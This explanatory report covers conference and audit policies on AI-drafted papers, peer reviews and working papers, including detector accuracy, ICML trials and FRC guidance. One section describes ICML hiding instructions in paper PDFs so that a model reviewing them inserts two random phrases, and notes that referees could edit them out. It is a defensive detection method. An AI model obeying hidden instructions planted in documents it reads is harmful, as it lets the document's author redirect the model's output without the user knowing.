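But the rule also allowed AI copy-editing, and papers from 2022 can't show how Pangram scores a copy-edited paper, so the chairs tested this separately. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter it in a dozen ways, from correcting the spelling to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. They report that Pangram flagged the passages from clearly impermissible uses and none from permissible ones. When the model completed a passage that a person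 had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

Ten passages is a very small sample. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of all copy-edited passages, it would still flag none out of ten about 6% of the time. The chairs acknowledge this limitation, and their high thresholds partly compensate for it. A 6,000-word paper with 60 windows needs 48 flags to score 80%. If each window independently had a one-in-four chance of a false flag, the paper would almost never get that many.

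The windows in a paper are not independent, because the same author wrote all of them with the same habits and tools. Someone who drafts a paper in Portuguese and has a model translate it will submit 60 windows in the model's English. The chairs classed translation as borderline permissible, along with heavy line editing, reorganising an argument and revising a text back and forth with an AI. Their tests can't show how many such papers would score above 80%, and authors who used AI in these ways are the most likely to have followed a reasonable reading of the rule and still got a high score.

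Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia explain the underlying problem, writing about academic venues in general rather than the position track. A detector estimates whether a model wrote the text, but a venue needs to know whether the author used AI in a way the rules allow. A more accurate detector would not solve this, because the text may not show the difference between allowed and prohibited use.

They also show that a good detector can flag more compliant papers than violations. Suppose it catches 80% of violations, wrongly flags 1% of compliant papers, and a conference receives 20,000 submissions. If 5% of them break the rule, the detector flags 800 violations and 190 compliant papers. If 1% break the rule, it flags 160 violations and 198 compliant papers.

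This objection is much weaker for the position track, where violations seem to have been common. If 300 of 970 papers broke the rule, the same detector would flag 240 of them and only about 7 of the 670 compliant papers. But that calculation assumes a false positive rate of 1% for every kind of permitted editing. If the rate were 10%, the detector would flag 67 compliant papers. The chairs' ten passages aren't enough to show which rate is right.

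After an accusation that AI had written a prize-winning short story, Emily (2026) raised a related question in *Pangram is not an oracle*: what does a detector's overall accuracy mean for its result on one text? An error rate of 0.1% describes the texts the auditors used. An author whose writing is unlike any of those texts may face a higher risk of error, and has no easy way to find out.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want a venue to decide how many false accusations it will tolerate before it sees any cases, and never to punish someone on a detector's output alone. The NeurIPS chairs instead changed the window size after seeing how the submissions scored, and rejected 77 papers on the score alone. In their defence, the change spared many authors, and the chairs published their thresholds and tests so other people can check their reasoning.

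### What the dossier had to contain

The authors of the other 123 papers could send the chairs a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history. They had to identify three versions:

- a draft from before the AI edits, to show that they had developed the substance without AI
- the text immediately after the AI's most substantial edits
- the final paper

The authors also had to supply an analysis showing that the AI's edits added no new substance and that later human edits reflected proper checking. The chairs would consider other evidence if the authors gave good reasons for it.

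Suppose the first draft argues that benchmark scores are misleading because test questions leak into training data, and that laboratories should therefore publish what they train on. If the second version makes the same argument in better English, the AI added no substance. If the second version also recommends fines for laboratories that refuse, the AI contributed an idea, which is a problem for the author even if he agrees with it. If the author then narrows a claim or corrects a citation, that suggests somebody read the text after the AI revised it.

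Comparing drafts gives much better evidence than a detector's score because it addresses what the AI added, and the author can dispute the result by pointing to a sentence. It also differs somewhat from the published rule. An author whose AI rewrote every sentence of a complete draft has gone well beyond copy-editing, but could pass because the ideas were already there. The chairs seem to have cared more about whose argument it was than who chose the words.

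The chairs deliberately put the burden of proof on authors. They thought it wrong to burden the whole research community with finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible use, and they expect this kind of record to become standard. That will be reasonable once authors know to keep one. The 2026 call for papers did not mention saving drafts, so an author who followed the rule but kept overwriting a single file could have had nothing to send.

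### What a version history leaves out

An author could ask a chatbot for a position worth defending, the best arguments for it and the likely objections, then type a rough draft themselves. That draft would count as the "pre-AI" version. If the AI then only polished the English, comparing the two versions would reveal no new substance, even though the argument came from a model.

The author may not even have broken the rule, because it allows AI in the research that leads to the paper. The dossier therefore does little to address the chairs' concern over credit. It does more to address their concern over checking, since someone who writes out an argument in their own words has at least read it and probably thought about it. A chat transcript would supply some of the missing evidence, but the chairs did not ask for one, and an author could leave out the conversation that mattered.

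The dossier also treats editing as proof of checking. An author who checks the AI's changes line by line and finds nothing wrong will leave no edits, while a careless author can leave plenty just by swapping adjectives. The chairs asked for one version from before the AI's work and one from after it, but authors who go back and forth with a model twenty times have no clear point at which the human draft ended.

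Authors who know the requirements in advance can also easily fabricate three snapshots, because a model that can write a finished paper can write a rough early draft too. Faking a full history, in which the text grows over several weeks with false starts and deleted paragraphs, takes more trouble, so the chairs should read the whole history and not only the versions the author picked.

The chairs did not ask these authors to explain or defend their arguments in person. Authors whose papers went to referees could discuss the reviews with them from 27 July to 3 August, but only in writing.

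### The unpublished appeals

NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 papers survived, or how many authors sent a dossier. NeurIPS (2026) repeated the figures and the chairs' reasons in its June newsletter. The track's calendar scheduled final decisions on papers for 24 September, so the chairs have presumably ruled on the appeals.

The results would help in judging the detector as well as the dossiers. If most authors who appealed had convincing drafts, then permitted editing often produced scores between 80% and 90%, and the chairs probably made mistakes when they rejected other papers in that range without appeal. A low success rate would be harder to interpret, because some authors will have broken the rule, but others may have kept no drafts or found it easier to withdraw the paper.

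### ICLR's rule for authors

In 2026, ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose reviews Zheng analysed, let authors write with AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that authors had to declare even routine language editing, which the main NeurIPS track exempts.

ICLR also used detectors, but only to choose papers for closer review by its area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a group of submissions. In a post responding to complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR promised to reject papers for extensive, undisclosed use of AI. But because detectors make mistakes, it would act only if an area chair or a more senior colleague found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that do not exist.

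An author accused of inventing a reference can answer by producing the paper that the area chair could not find. An invented reference also shows that the author never tried to look it up. But authors can check their references in an hour and leave the rest of the AI's draft unread, so ICLR's approach misses authors who are only slightly less careless than the ones it catches. This matters more for a position paper than for a paper with experiments that others can repeat, because a position paper's references may all be real even if nobody has thought through the argument.

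A disclosure rule also needs editors who will enforce it. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes receiving three requests within two months to review papers he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. The editors told him they would not act on this, but that he could mention his concerns in a critical review.

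As his title indicates, Munger wants editors to reject such papers for being bad. Editors would then not have to prove who wrote them, and this would be fairer to authors who used AI well. But someone has to read a paper closely to find out that it is bad, and the NeurIPS chairs were trying to spare their referees that work.

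## Peer reviews written with AI at ICLR and ICML

A referee can give a paper to a model and submit the model's criticisms as the review. The review is then AI-drafted work with the referee as its author, and an area chair has to decide how far to rely on it. Editors who count on referees to catch bad AI-written papers are assuming that the referees read the papers themselves.

ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, had 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 papers in 2026, or about 14 papers each. Area chairs mostly work from the reviews. They take a doubt about a proof more seriously when two referees raise it, because the referees seem to have found the problem separately. Each review therefore has to contain an expert's judgment, and the reviews have to be independent of each other. AI-written reviews can lack that judgment or independence even when they contain no mistakes.

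### Pangram's count at ICLR

In November 2025 Pangram, the company whose detector the NeurIPS chairs later used, analysed the public reviews for ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which reused Pangram's labels, put the total at 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers.

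Pangram sells the detector, and Emi's post urges conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, so the company gains if people find the number alarming. But it published its results and ran a control on ICLR 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT came out. The detector sorts text into five classes, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classed about 1 in 1,000 of the older reviews as lightly edited by AI, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

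Like the NeurIPS chairs' test on old papers, the control suggests that the detector rarely mistakes unaided writing for AI, but it doesn't show how the detector classifies a referee's own rough notes that a model has turned into paragraphs. Pangram intends the middle classes for such cases, but the boundaries may be unreliable. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on peer reviews and found it difficult to identify AI text in a single review. The 21% figure is stronger evidence that AI worded the reviews than that it judged the papers.

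Emi argues that AI did the judging too, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, which shouldn't happen if referees only used AI to phrase their own opinions. But the scores could also differ because referees who let AI write for them may be more lenient to begin with. An earlier ICLR study, summarised in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), found that AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. This comparison controls for differences between papers, but not between referees.

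### How ICLR responded

That November, ICLR warned that referees who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. According to its later retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. It asked them to treat a flag as one sign of poor quality, much as they would treat a review that was too short. ICLR did not want to penalise referees who had used AI for the writing but made reasonable judgments. Referees who repeatedly write poor reviews will lose their place in the pool.

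This is fair to referees, but it leaves the area chair with a difficult job. Emi relays the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. To check a review's claim that the experiments are too small, for example, somebody has to read about the experiments.

ICLR asks for more evidence in 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires referees who generate or edit any part of a review with AI to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. The policy suggests they consider skipping the AI and sending the original. An honest referee's original assessment would show an area chair what the referee thought before using the model. But a referee with no opinion of the paper can have a model write that assessment too, just as a NeurIPS author could have one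 write an early draft.

### ICML's two policies

ICML banned AI from reviewing in 2025 and surveyed past referees before setting its rules for 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban for their own reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Only 74 people answered, but the organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate a large group, so they adopted two rules.

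Under the conservative policy, referees could not use language models. Under the permissive one, they could use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but they could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, an outline or a draft.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their paper only if they were willing to follow it when they refereed other papers. Referees said whether they preferred one policy or would accept either. ICML matched papers with compatible referees and gave each referee one policy for all their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the conservative policy's ban.

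### Two phrases hidden in every paper

The organisers also set a trap, outlined in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. They added instructions to each paper's PDF that a model would read but a person would not see, telling the model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew these phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a review containing both almost certainly came from a model that had processed that file. People then checked every match, in case the referee had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

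ICML's organisers found 795 reviews, by 506 referees, that broke the ban. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 referees from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. For every submission, the authors have to nominate one of themselves to referee other papers. The referees caught included 398 nominated this way, some for more than one submission, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they were nominated for. (The organisers' post at first tied the rejections to all 506 referees, and they corrected it in March 2026.) Co-authors lost their papers too, even if they knew nothing about the reviews.

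The phrases are much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but they reveal only some violations. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless referees, who give the PDF to a model and paste in its answer. Others could edit the phrases out, and some models didn't follow the instructions. The method was also public for almost the whole review period.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, measured AI use at ICML in other ways as well:

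| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Referees who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Referees who said they had used AI in a prohibited way | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews Pangram did not class as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught, so the 22.5% who admitted breaking the ban are additional violators. The phrases detect little of the AI use. In the permissive column, more than nine in ten referees said they had used AI, but only 2.9% of the reviews contained both phrases. The Pangram figures come from a sample of referees whom ICML had randomly assigned to a policy. These figures are less certain evidence of violations because the ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers, which may also leave traces in the text.

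This suggests that the true number of violations is far above 795, but it doesn't show that the flagged reviews were bad. The organisers write that they are "not making a judgment call about the quality of flagged reviews". One referee may have studied the paper for a day and then had a model write up their notes with the PDF attached, while another never opened the paper. The phrases could appear in both reviews. ICML punished these referees for breaking an agreement, which didn't require assessing their reviews.

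Most of the AI users in the survey said they had used AI to polish their text or understand the paper, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. About one in six did not say this of reviews they had submitted as their own.

### Allowing AI barely changed the decisions

ICML also ran a randomized trial. It took the papers whose authors had agreed to either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in outcomes. The acceptance rate was 27.0% for papers under the ban and 26.5% for the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where ICML allowed AI, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

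Length may explain some of that better rating. Adjusting for length halved the difference, and in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, people rated reviews more highly after researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information. A long review used to suggest that the referee had put in effort, and area chairs may still read it that way.

The trial is good evidence that a ban like ICML's has little effect on which papers are accepted. It is weaker evidence about the effects of AI-written reviews, because many referees used AI under both policies. In the Pangram sample, the ban changed the share of reviews with apparent AI involvement by only 13 percentage points. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.3 points, the two groups' average scores would differ by about 0.04 points (0.13 × 0.3), too small for the trial to detect. AI use can also make reviewers' criticisms more alike without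 changing their scores.

### When referees use the same model

Suppose a paper has a serious flaw that each referee has a 40% chance of noticing. Three referees who work separately will all miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If all three paste in the same answer from a model that also has a 40% chance of noticing the flaw, they will all miss it 60% of the time. If that answer contains a mistaken criticism, the area chair sees three people making it and assumes it must be right.

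In practice, a model gives different answers to different people, so the loss is smaller. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, estimated how much reviews of the same paper overlap by having a model list the problems each review raises and match them. If the shorter of two reviews raises five problems and the other raises one of them, the overlap is 20%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The typical review raised as many problems as before, but a third review added only 5.46 new ones, compared with 6.12 a year earlier. ICLR's demand that reviewers write their own assessments evidently did not prevent the increase in overlap.

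AI probably accounts for part of the increase. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector had flagged for AI use overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Shared style explains little of this, since having a model polish old human reviews raised their overlap by only half a point. Reviews from before ChatGPT with relatively high detector scores showed no similar gap. But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and Gusev cannot tell how much of that came from AI use the detector missed.

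In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev discloses supplying the idea and outlining the experiments, while two AI models wrote all the code and text. Readers have to decide whether to accept the results, and they can't tell from the paper how closely Gusev checked the models' work. But the ICLR reviews are public, so someone else can repeat the count.

Baumann and colleagues, who argue that today's AI should not write reviews, had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and found signs of the same problem. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. When a reviewer asks the same question about a fifth of the papers, an area chair has little reason to take it as a sign that anyone considered the particular paper.

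They also compared how well scores from real ICLR reviews predicted acceptance. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average score from human reviews was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for reviews that Pangram had classed as AI-generated. That may overstate the difference in quality, because ICLR had told area chairs which reviews its own detectors flagged, and the chairs may have given those reviews less weight.

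Area chairs may not notice the repetition if they don't compare the reviews themselves. In the ICML survey, 47% of the 160 area chairs who responded had used AI for their duties. Nearly half of those who described their use said they had used it to combine points from different reviews.

### AI criticisms can be better than human ones

The loss of independence would matter less if AI reviews were much better individually, and some evidence suggests they can be. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence in the review. Criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three criteria 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for those from the best human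 referee on each paper.

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human referee, but its correct criticisms were more often important. Part of that advantage may come from the instructions. The researchers asked the model for at most five criticisms, with evidence for each, while the human reviews averaged almost nine and included small points that authors might still want to know about. The model also had the paper's code and a web search tool. A referee who just pastes a PDF into a chatbot will probably get worse criticisms, though current models are better than GPT-5.2.

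Quality and independence did not go together in this study. When two different AI models reviewed the same paper, 21% of the pairs of criticisms compared were the same, against 3% for two human reviewers. But an AI review overlapped with a human one only slightly more than two human reviews did. Adding one AI review to a panel therefore reduces diversity only a little, while replacing all the referees with AI reduces it a lot. Developers may be able to limit that loss. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system that varies its literature search between runs and scores 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees.

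AI may also change what referees write about. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews devoted more of their text to summarising the paper and less to its originality. An area chair can get a summary from the abstract but relies on specialists to say whether the work is new.

### AI feedback on a finished review

In 2025, ICLR tried a use of AI that left the first judgment to the referee. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial covering nearly 45,000 reviews. About an hour after a referee submitted a review, an AI system could send private comments on it. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms.

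Of the referees who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them clearer and more informative. If a referee has written only that a method is "not novel", the system can prompt the referee to name the earlier work it resembles, but the referee has to know the answer or get it from another model. The trial did not test whether the feedback made reviews more accurate.

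### AI reviews that the conference orders itself

A conference can also commission AI reviews openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, which covers AI research in general, gave every paper in full review for its 2026 conference one clearly labelled AI review. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day, for less than a dollar each. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human referees.

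In a survey of authors, referees and more senior organisers, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among the referees and organisers, 49.4% said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught. Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so these results are opinions and not a test of accuracy.

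The label changes how an area chair treats a review. If they read in an unlabelled review that equation 7 is wrong, they may accept it because an expert seems to have checked. If the same criticism comes from a labelled AI review, they know to check the equation or ask a referee who can. They also know that the AI review is one system's opinion, whereas three secretly AI-written reviews look like three experts agreeing. The human referees are still there and remain responsible for judging whether the paper is original or important.

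In the ICML survey, 53.9% supported some kind of trial of labelled AI reviews and 29.9% opposed it. Referees who see the AI review before writing their own may simply follow it, though a conference could withhold it until they have submitted theirs. An official AI review also doesn't stop referees from secretly using AI themselves.

Emi suggests placing an official review from the best available model beside the human ones, to check that the humans are not just restating obvious criticisms. If a referee's review closely matches the official AI review, the area chair can't tell whether the referee copied a model or found the same faults independently. But either way, the area chair has learned little from the referee's review, and can ask the referee about something the AI did not mention.

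## Audit files and assurance reports drafted with AI

Auditing standards require an audit partner to read the text and question the people who produced it, whereas an area chair usually has only the text of a review. This should make audit one of the fields best prepared for AI drafting, although much depends on what the partner thinks to ask.

### How a firm reviews its own audit

A company's directors prepare its annual accounts. An outside audit firm then gives investors an opinion on whether the accounts contain material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to affect an investor's decisions. The firm's staff test parts of the accounts and write up each test in a working paper, and these papers make up the audit file.

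Suppose customers owe a company £50 million, and the directors expect never to collect £2 million of it, or 4%. A junior auditor compares that rate with losses in earlier years, checks which customers have paid since the year end, and reads the company's letters to its largest late payer. She writes this up in a working paper and concludes that 4% is reasonable. A senior colleague reads the paper and sends back questions, such as why she left out a customer that went bankrupt in January. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, concentrates on the hardest judgments and signs the opinion.

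International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 230 requires an audit file that lets an experienced auditor who had no part in the audit understand what the team tested, what evidence it obtained, and how it reached its conclusions on significant matters. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. ISA 220 makes the engagement partner responsible for directing the team and reviewing its work. Before signing, the partner must review the file and talk to the team to establish that the evidence supports the opinion, but doesn't have to read every page.

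Under ISA 230, a spoken explanation can clarify a working paper but can't support a conclusion by itself. If the junior can defend the 4% figure but recorded no evidence for it, the file is inadequate. AI drafting makes the opposite problem more likely, in which the working paper looks complete but the junior can't explain the figure. A reviewer who only reads the file may well miss this problem.

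Even before AI, audit files could look complete and hide poor work. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UK audit regulator's recent cases, lists among the recurring faults a lack of professional scepticism, meaning an unwillingness to take the client's word. A reviewer used to find traces of scepticism in a working paper, such as a note that the junior went back to the credit controller because the controller's first answer didn't match the bank records. An AI model can write the same note when nobody asked the follow-up question.

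It is unclear how common AI-drafted working papers are. The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) from the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports that some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation. But FRC inspectors saw only limited use of it in the past year's audits, so the published evidence is mainly guidance about what could go wrong.

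### Draft working papers without a label

The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025) covers what firms should record about their AI tools. It treats tools that perform audit procedures differently from tools that help with paperwork, and lists those that write first drafts of working papers in the second group.

| | Tool that performs an audit procedure | Tool that drafts a working paper |
|---|---|---|
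| The firm's central records | What the tool does, when staff may use it, why the firm trusts it, what training staff get | The same |
| The audit file | What the tool does, which version and prompts the team used, why it was suitable, how the team used the output | Possibly nothing |

The team has to mention a drafting tool in the file only if an experienced auditor would need to know about it to understand the basis for the opinion or a significant matter. It may mention the tool anyway if that would help a reviewer.

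The FRC wants to avoid over-documentation, which takes time away from the audit itself. In its example, a language model researches the company's business. If the auditor checks every output against the cited source, the team may not need to record much about the tool. This is reasonable, and it fits the view that it doesn't matter who drafted a document if someone has checked its contents.

A first draft written by AI can contain the conclusion. If the junior did her tests and a tool turned her notes into paragraphs, the partner loses little by not knowing a tool was used. If the tool read the payment records and wrote that 4% was reasonable, it came close to performing the procedure, and the team should arguably document it that way. The FRC leaves this to professional judgment. If the working paper is unlabelled, neither the partner who receives it nor an inspector who opens the file two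 years later can tell which happened.

The FRC warns readers that an AI tool converted the web versions of its AI guidance from PDF and that nobody checked the result, and it refers them to the official version. A partner would find a similar note useful at the top of a working paper.

### The FRC's three categories of risk

The FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* in March 2026. It covers language models and agentic systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. It is written for the central teams that build a firm's tools, not the partners who sign audits. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the guidance came out of a working group that included eight audit firms, so it partly reflects what those firms already considered good practice.

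The guidance divides the risks to an audit into three categories:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool produces something wrong or incomplete | An auditor asks the tool to assess each of a company's controls separately, so it misses a weakness they share |
| Misuse of output | The output is fine, but the auditor relies on it for the wrong thing | An auditor treats a summary of the leases in some contracts as a summary of the whole contracts |
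| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's approach falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works as intended | The firm overestimates how well a tool finds risky contracts and so does too little other work |

The FRC also lists five kinds of faulty output from language models. An AI-drafted working paper on the 4% loss rate might include an invented payment (hallucination), leave out the bankrupt customer (omission), describe a disputed invoice as merely late (distortion), assume without grounds that next year will resemble last year (faulty reasoning), or give the rate as 4% in one paragraph and 5% in another (inconsistency). A senior who reads only the working paper can catch the inconsistency and perhaps the faulty reasoning. Somebody has to check the company's records to catch the other three.

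Firms can reduce the risk of bad output by designing the tool well, by testing and approving it before use (the FRC calls this certification), by training staff and setting rules, and by having people review what it produces. The FRC lets firms do less of one of these and more of another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests, staff may need to review its output less closely. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is less informative, so review may need to be more thorough.

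The FRC will also accept a tool that makes mistakes if it still improves the audit. Suppose a company has 6,000 contracts and has recorded the revenue from 30 of them wrongly. An auditor who reads 60 contracts at random will find, on average, 0.3 of the wrong ones. A tool that reads all 6,000 and flags 70% of the wrong ones will find 21. If it also flags 2% of the correct contracts by mistake, the auditor has about 140 contracts to read, but a random sample of 140 would contain only 0.7 of the wrong ones on average. Auditors usually choose samples by risk, not at random, so the real gain would be smaller.

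### What human review has to involve

The FRC uses "human in the loop" to mean a person who directs the tool, authorises its actions or reviews its output while it is in use. On most audits this will be the member of staff who submits the working paper, so they will be reviewing their own draft before the senior reviews it.

The FRC expects the auditor to know enough to recognise a faulty output and to compare the output with their own understanding of the company. Sometimes the auditor may also need to form an independent view. For example, if a tool lists the risks that the accounts are materially wrong, the auditor may need to think of possible risks themselves. The guidance doesn't specify when, but this would presumably work better before they see the tool's list, because a plausible list makes it hard to think of risks that it leaves out.

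This has the author redo some of the thinking that drafting used to require. It is probably the most useful part of the guidance for anyone who wants the working paper to reflect a person's judgment. It is also the part a firm under time pressure will most want to cut, and the FRC lets the firm decide how extensive the review should be.

*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, collects reactions from practitioners. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology faculty board, was disappointed that the guidance gave automation bias a single paragraph, on page 35. The guidance also mentions the bias in several other places, once as a reason a person might make a bad decision about how an agentic system should proceed. Its main remedy is to teach staff about the bias and how to avoid it. Awareness alone is a weak defence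 against a habit that people mostly don't notice in themselves. Ian Pay, also of ICAEW, objected that the guidance assumes firms have technology and methodology specialists, which small firms don't. Small firms depend on outside suppliers, and he thought the guidance didn't cover that dependence in enough detail.

### A summary of board minutes, step by step

The guidance contains two worked examples about an imaginary firm. In one, the firm builds a tool to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings. Auditors read these minutes at the start of an audit to see where the accounts might be wrong.

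Before any auditor uses the tool, specialists at the firm write its prompts and test it on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries. They revise the prompts when the tests reveal faults. An audit then goes as follows:

1. The tool splits the minutes into short passages and gives each one a fixed label that it can cite.
2. A language model summarises each meeting separately.
3. The model looks at all the minutes together for themes that only emerge over the year.
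4. It combines the results into one summary. The prompts tell it to include anything of doubtful relevance, add nothing that isn't in the minutes, and cite a passage for every point.
5. The auditor reviews the summary and reads the minutes themselves to check that it is complete and accurate. They look more closely at the cited passages if a point affects the risk assessment or contradicts what they knew about the company.
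6. The auditor records in the file that they used a generative AI tool, and how its output affected their further work and conclusions.

Step 3 could reveal a pattern that a tired reader would miss. Suppose the directors discuss a late-paying customer in March, ask the bank for more time in June and postpone buying machinery in October. Each item looks routine in that meeting's minutes, but together they suggest that the company is short of cash.

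The tool saves little time because the auditor still has to read all the minutes. The imaginary firm considers whether a more elaborate system could replace this reading, but decides that current models may not be consistent enough. The firm can tolerate more mistakes from the tool because a person reads the original minutes.

The safeguard depends on the auditor doing that reading. An auditor with 200 pages of minutes and a good six-page summary will be tempted to check only the citations. That catches invented and distorted points but not omissions, since an omitted point has no citation. The file may look the same whether the auditor read the minutes or only checked the citations. A partner could find out by asking about something the summary left out, but someone would first have to read the minutes to find the omission.

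### Contracts that nobody reads

In the FRC's other example, the firm relies on testing instead. A tool reads all of a company's sales contracts and scores each one by how likely it is to have led to mistakes in recorded revenue. Warning signs include a refund clause and doubt about when the customer takes control of the goods. Auditors then examine the contracts whose scores exceed a threshold.

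The firm relies mainly on its earlier tests of the tool on many kinds of contract. Nobody checks how the tool classified each contract in the audit. The auditor considers whether the overall selection makes sense for the company, answers questions the tool refers to a person, and watches for signs of a wider problem while examining the selected contracts.

If a mistake by the tool keeps a contract out of the selection, the auditor will probably never learn of it. Suppose a refund clause scores 2 points, doubt about control scores 4, and the threshold is 5. A contract with both scores 6, so an auditor reads it. If the tool overlooks the refund clause, the contract scores 4 and is not selected. But auditors didn't read most contracts before such tools existed either, and a tool whose error rate the firm has measured may be a better basis for choosing contracts than a junior auditor's hunch.

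The example is a serious argument for testing the tool instead of scrutinising the author. It seems persuasive when the tool chooses a sample, because an auditor then examines each selected contract. It would be much weaker if the tool drafted the conclusion about the loss rate. The firm can measure how often a tool misses a refund clause by comparing its answers with the contracts, but at the time of the audit there is no agreed loss rate to check the conclusion against.

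The partner now also relies on specialists elsewhere in the firm, who set the weights and ran the tests. The partner can question the junior about the selected contracts but may not be able to judge the specialists' work. Firms didn't have strong evidence of their own in 2025 about the effects of such tools. The FRC (2025) reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools and found, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*, that the firms did not formally measure how these tools affected audit quality.

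### Explaining the use of AI years later

Using AI does not change who is responsible for an audit. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced the March guidance, restates the existing position that "the human auditor is always accountable". Lawyers Jones and Highley (2026) write in *AI* that an auditor is unlikely to have a defence merely because an AI system made the error. They also doubt that liability will shift to the technology's supplier, whose contract will probably exclude it, though no case has yet tested this.

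The FRC expects more from people under investigation than a signature on the opinion. Clyde & Co report that the FRC's 2026 enforcement review calls for them to be able to identify, explain and justify their use of AI. Reviewers of AI-drafted code said they wanted something similar from authors, and the FRC can call people to an interview to get it.

The questions may come very late, however. The cases that the FRC settled in the year to March 2026 took 50 months on average, according to Clyde & Co. By then the junior may have left the profession and the firm may have retired the model. The partner will have to rely on the firm's records, and if the file doesn't show that AI drafted the working paper, even an honest partner could find it hard to tell. The FRC now wants firms' data retention policies to cover the use of AI. Jones and Highley advise firms to be able to show how far the team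 used a tool, how they reviewed its output and why they considered the result reliable. A firm that follows this advice will record more than the June 2025 guidance calls for when a tool only drafts.

The FRC sends people a bundle of material before an interview so that they have a fair chance to prepare. The interview is therefore a much better test of whether they can account for the work now than of whether they understood it when they signed.

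In July 2026 the FRC announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. It promised to publish its observations but does not appear to have done so yet. In November it issued separate guidance on staying independent of clients while using AI and other technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

### The US regulator

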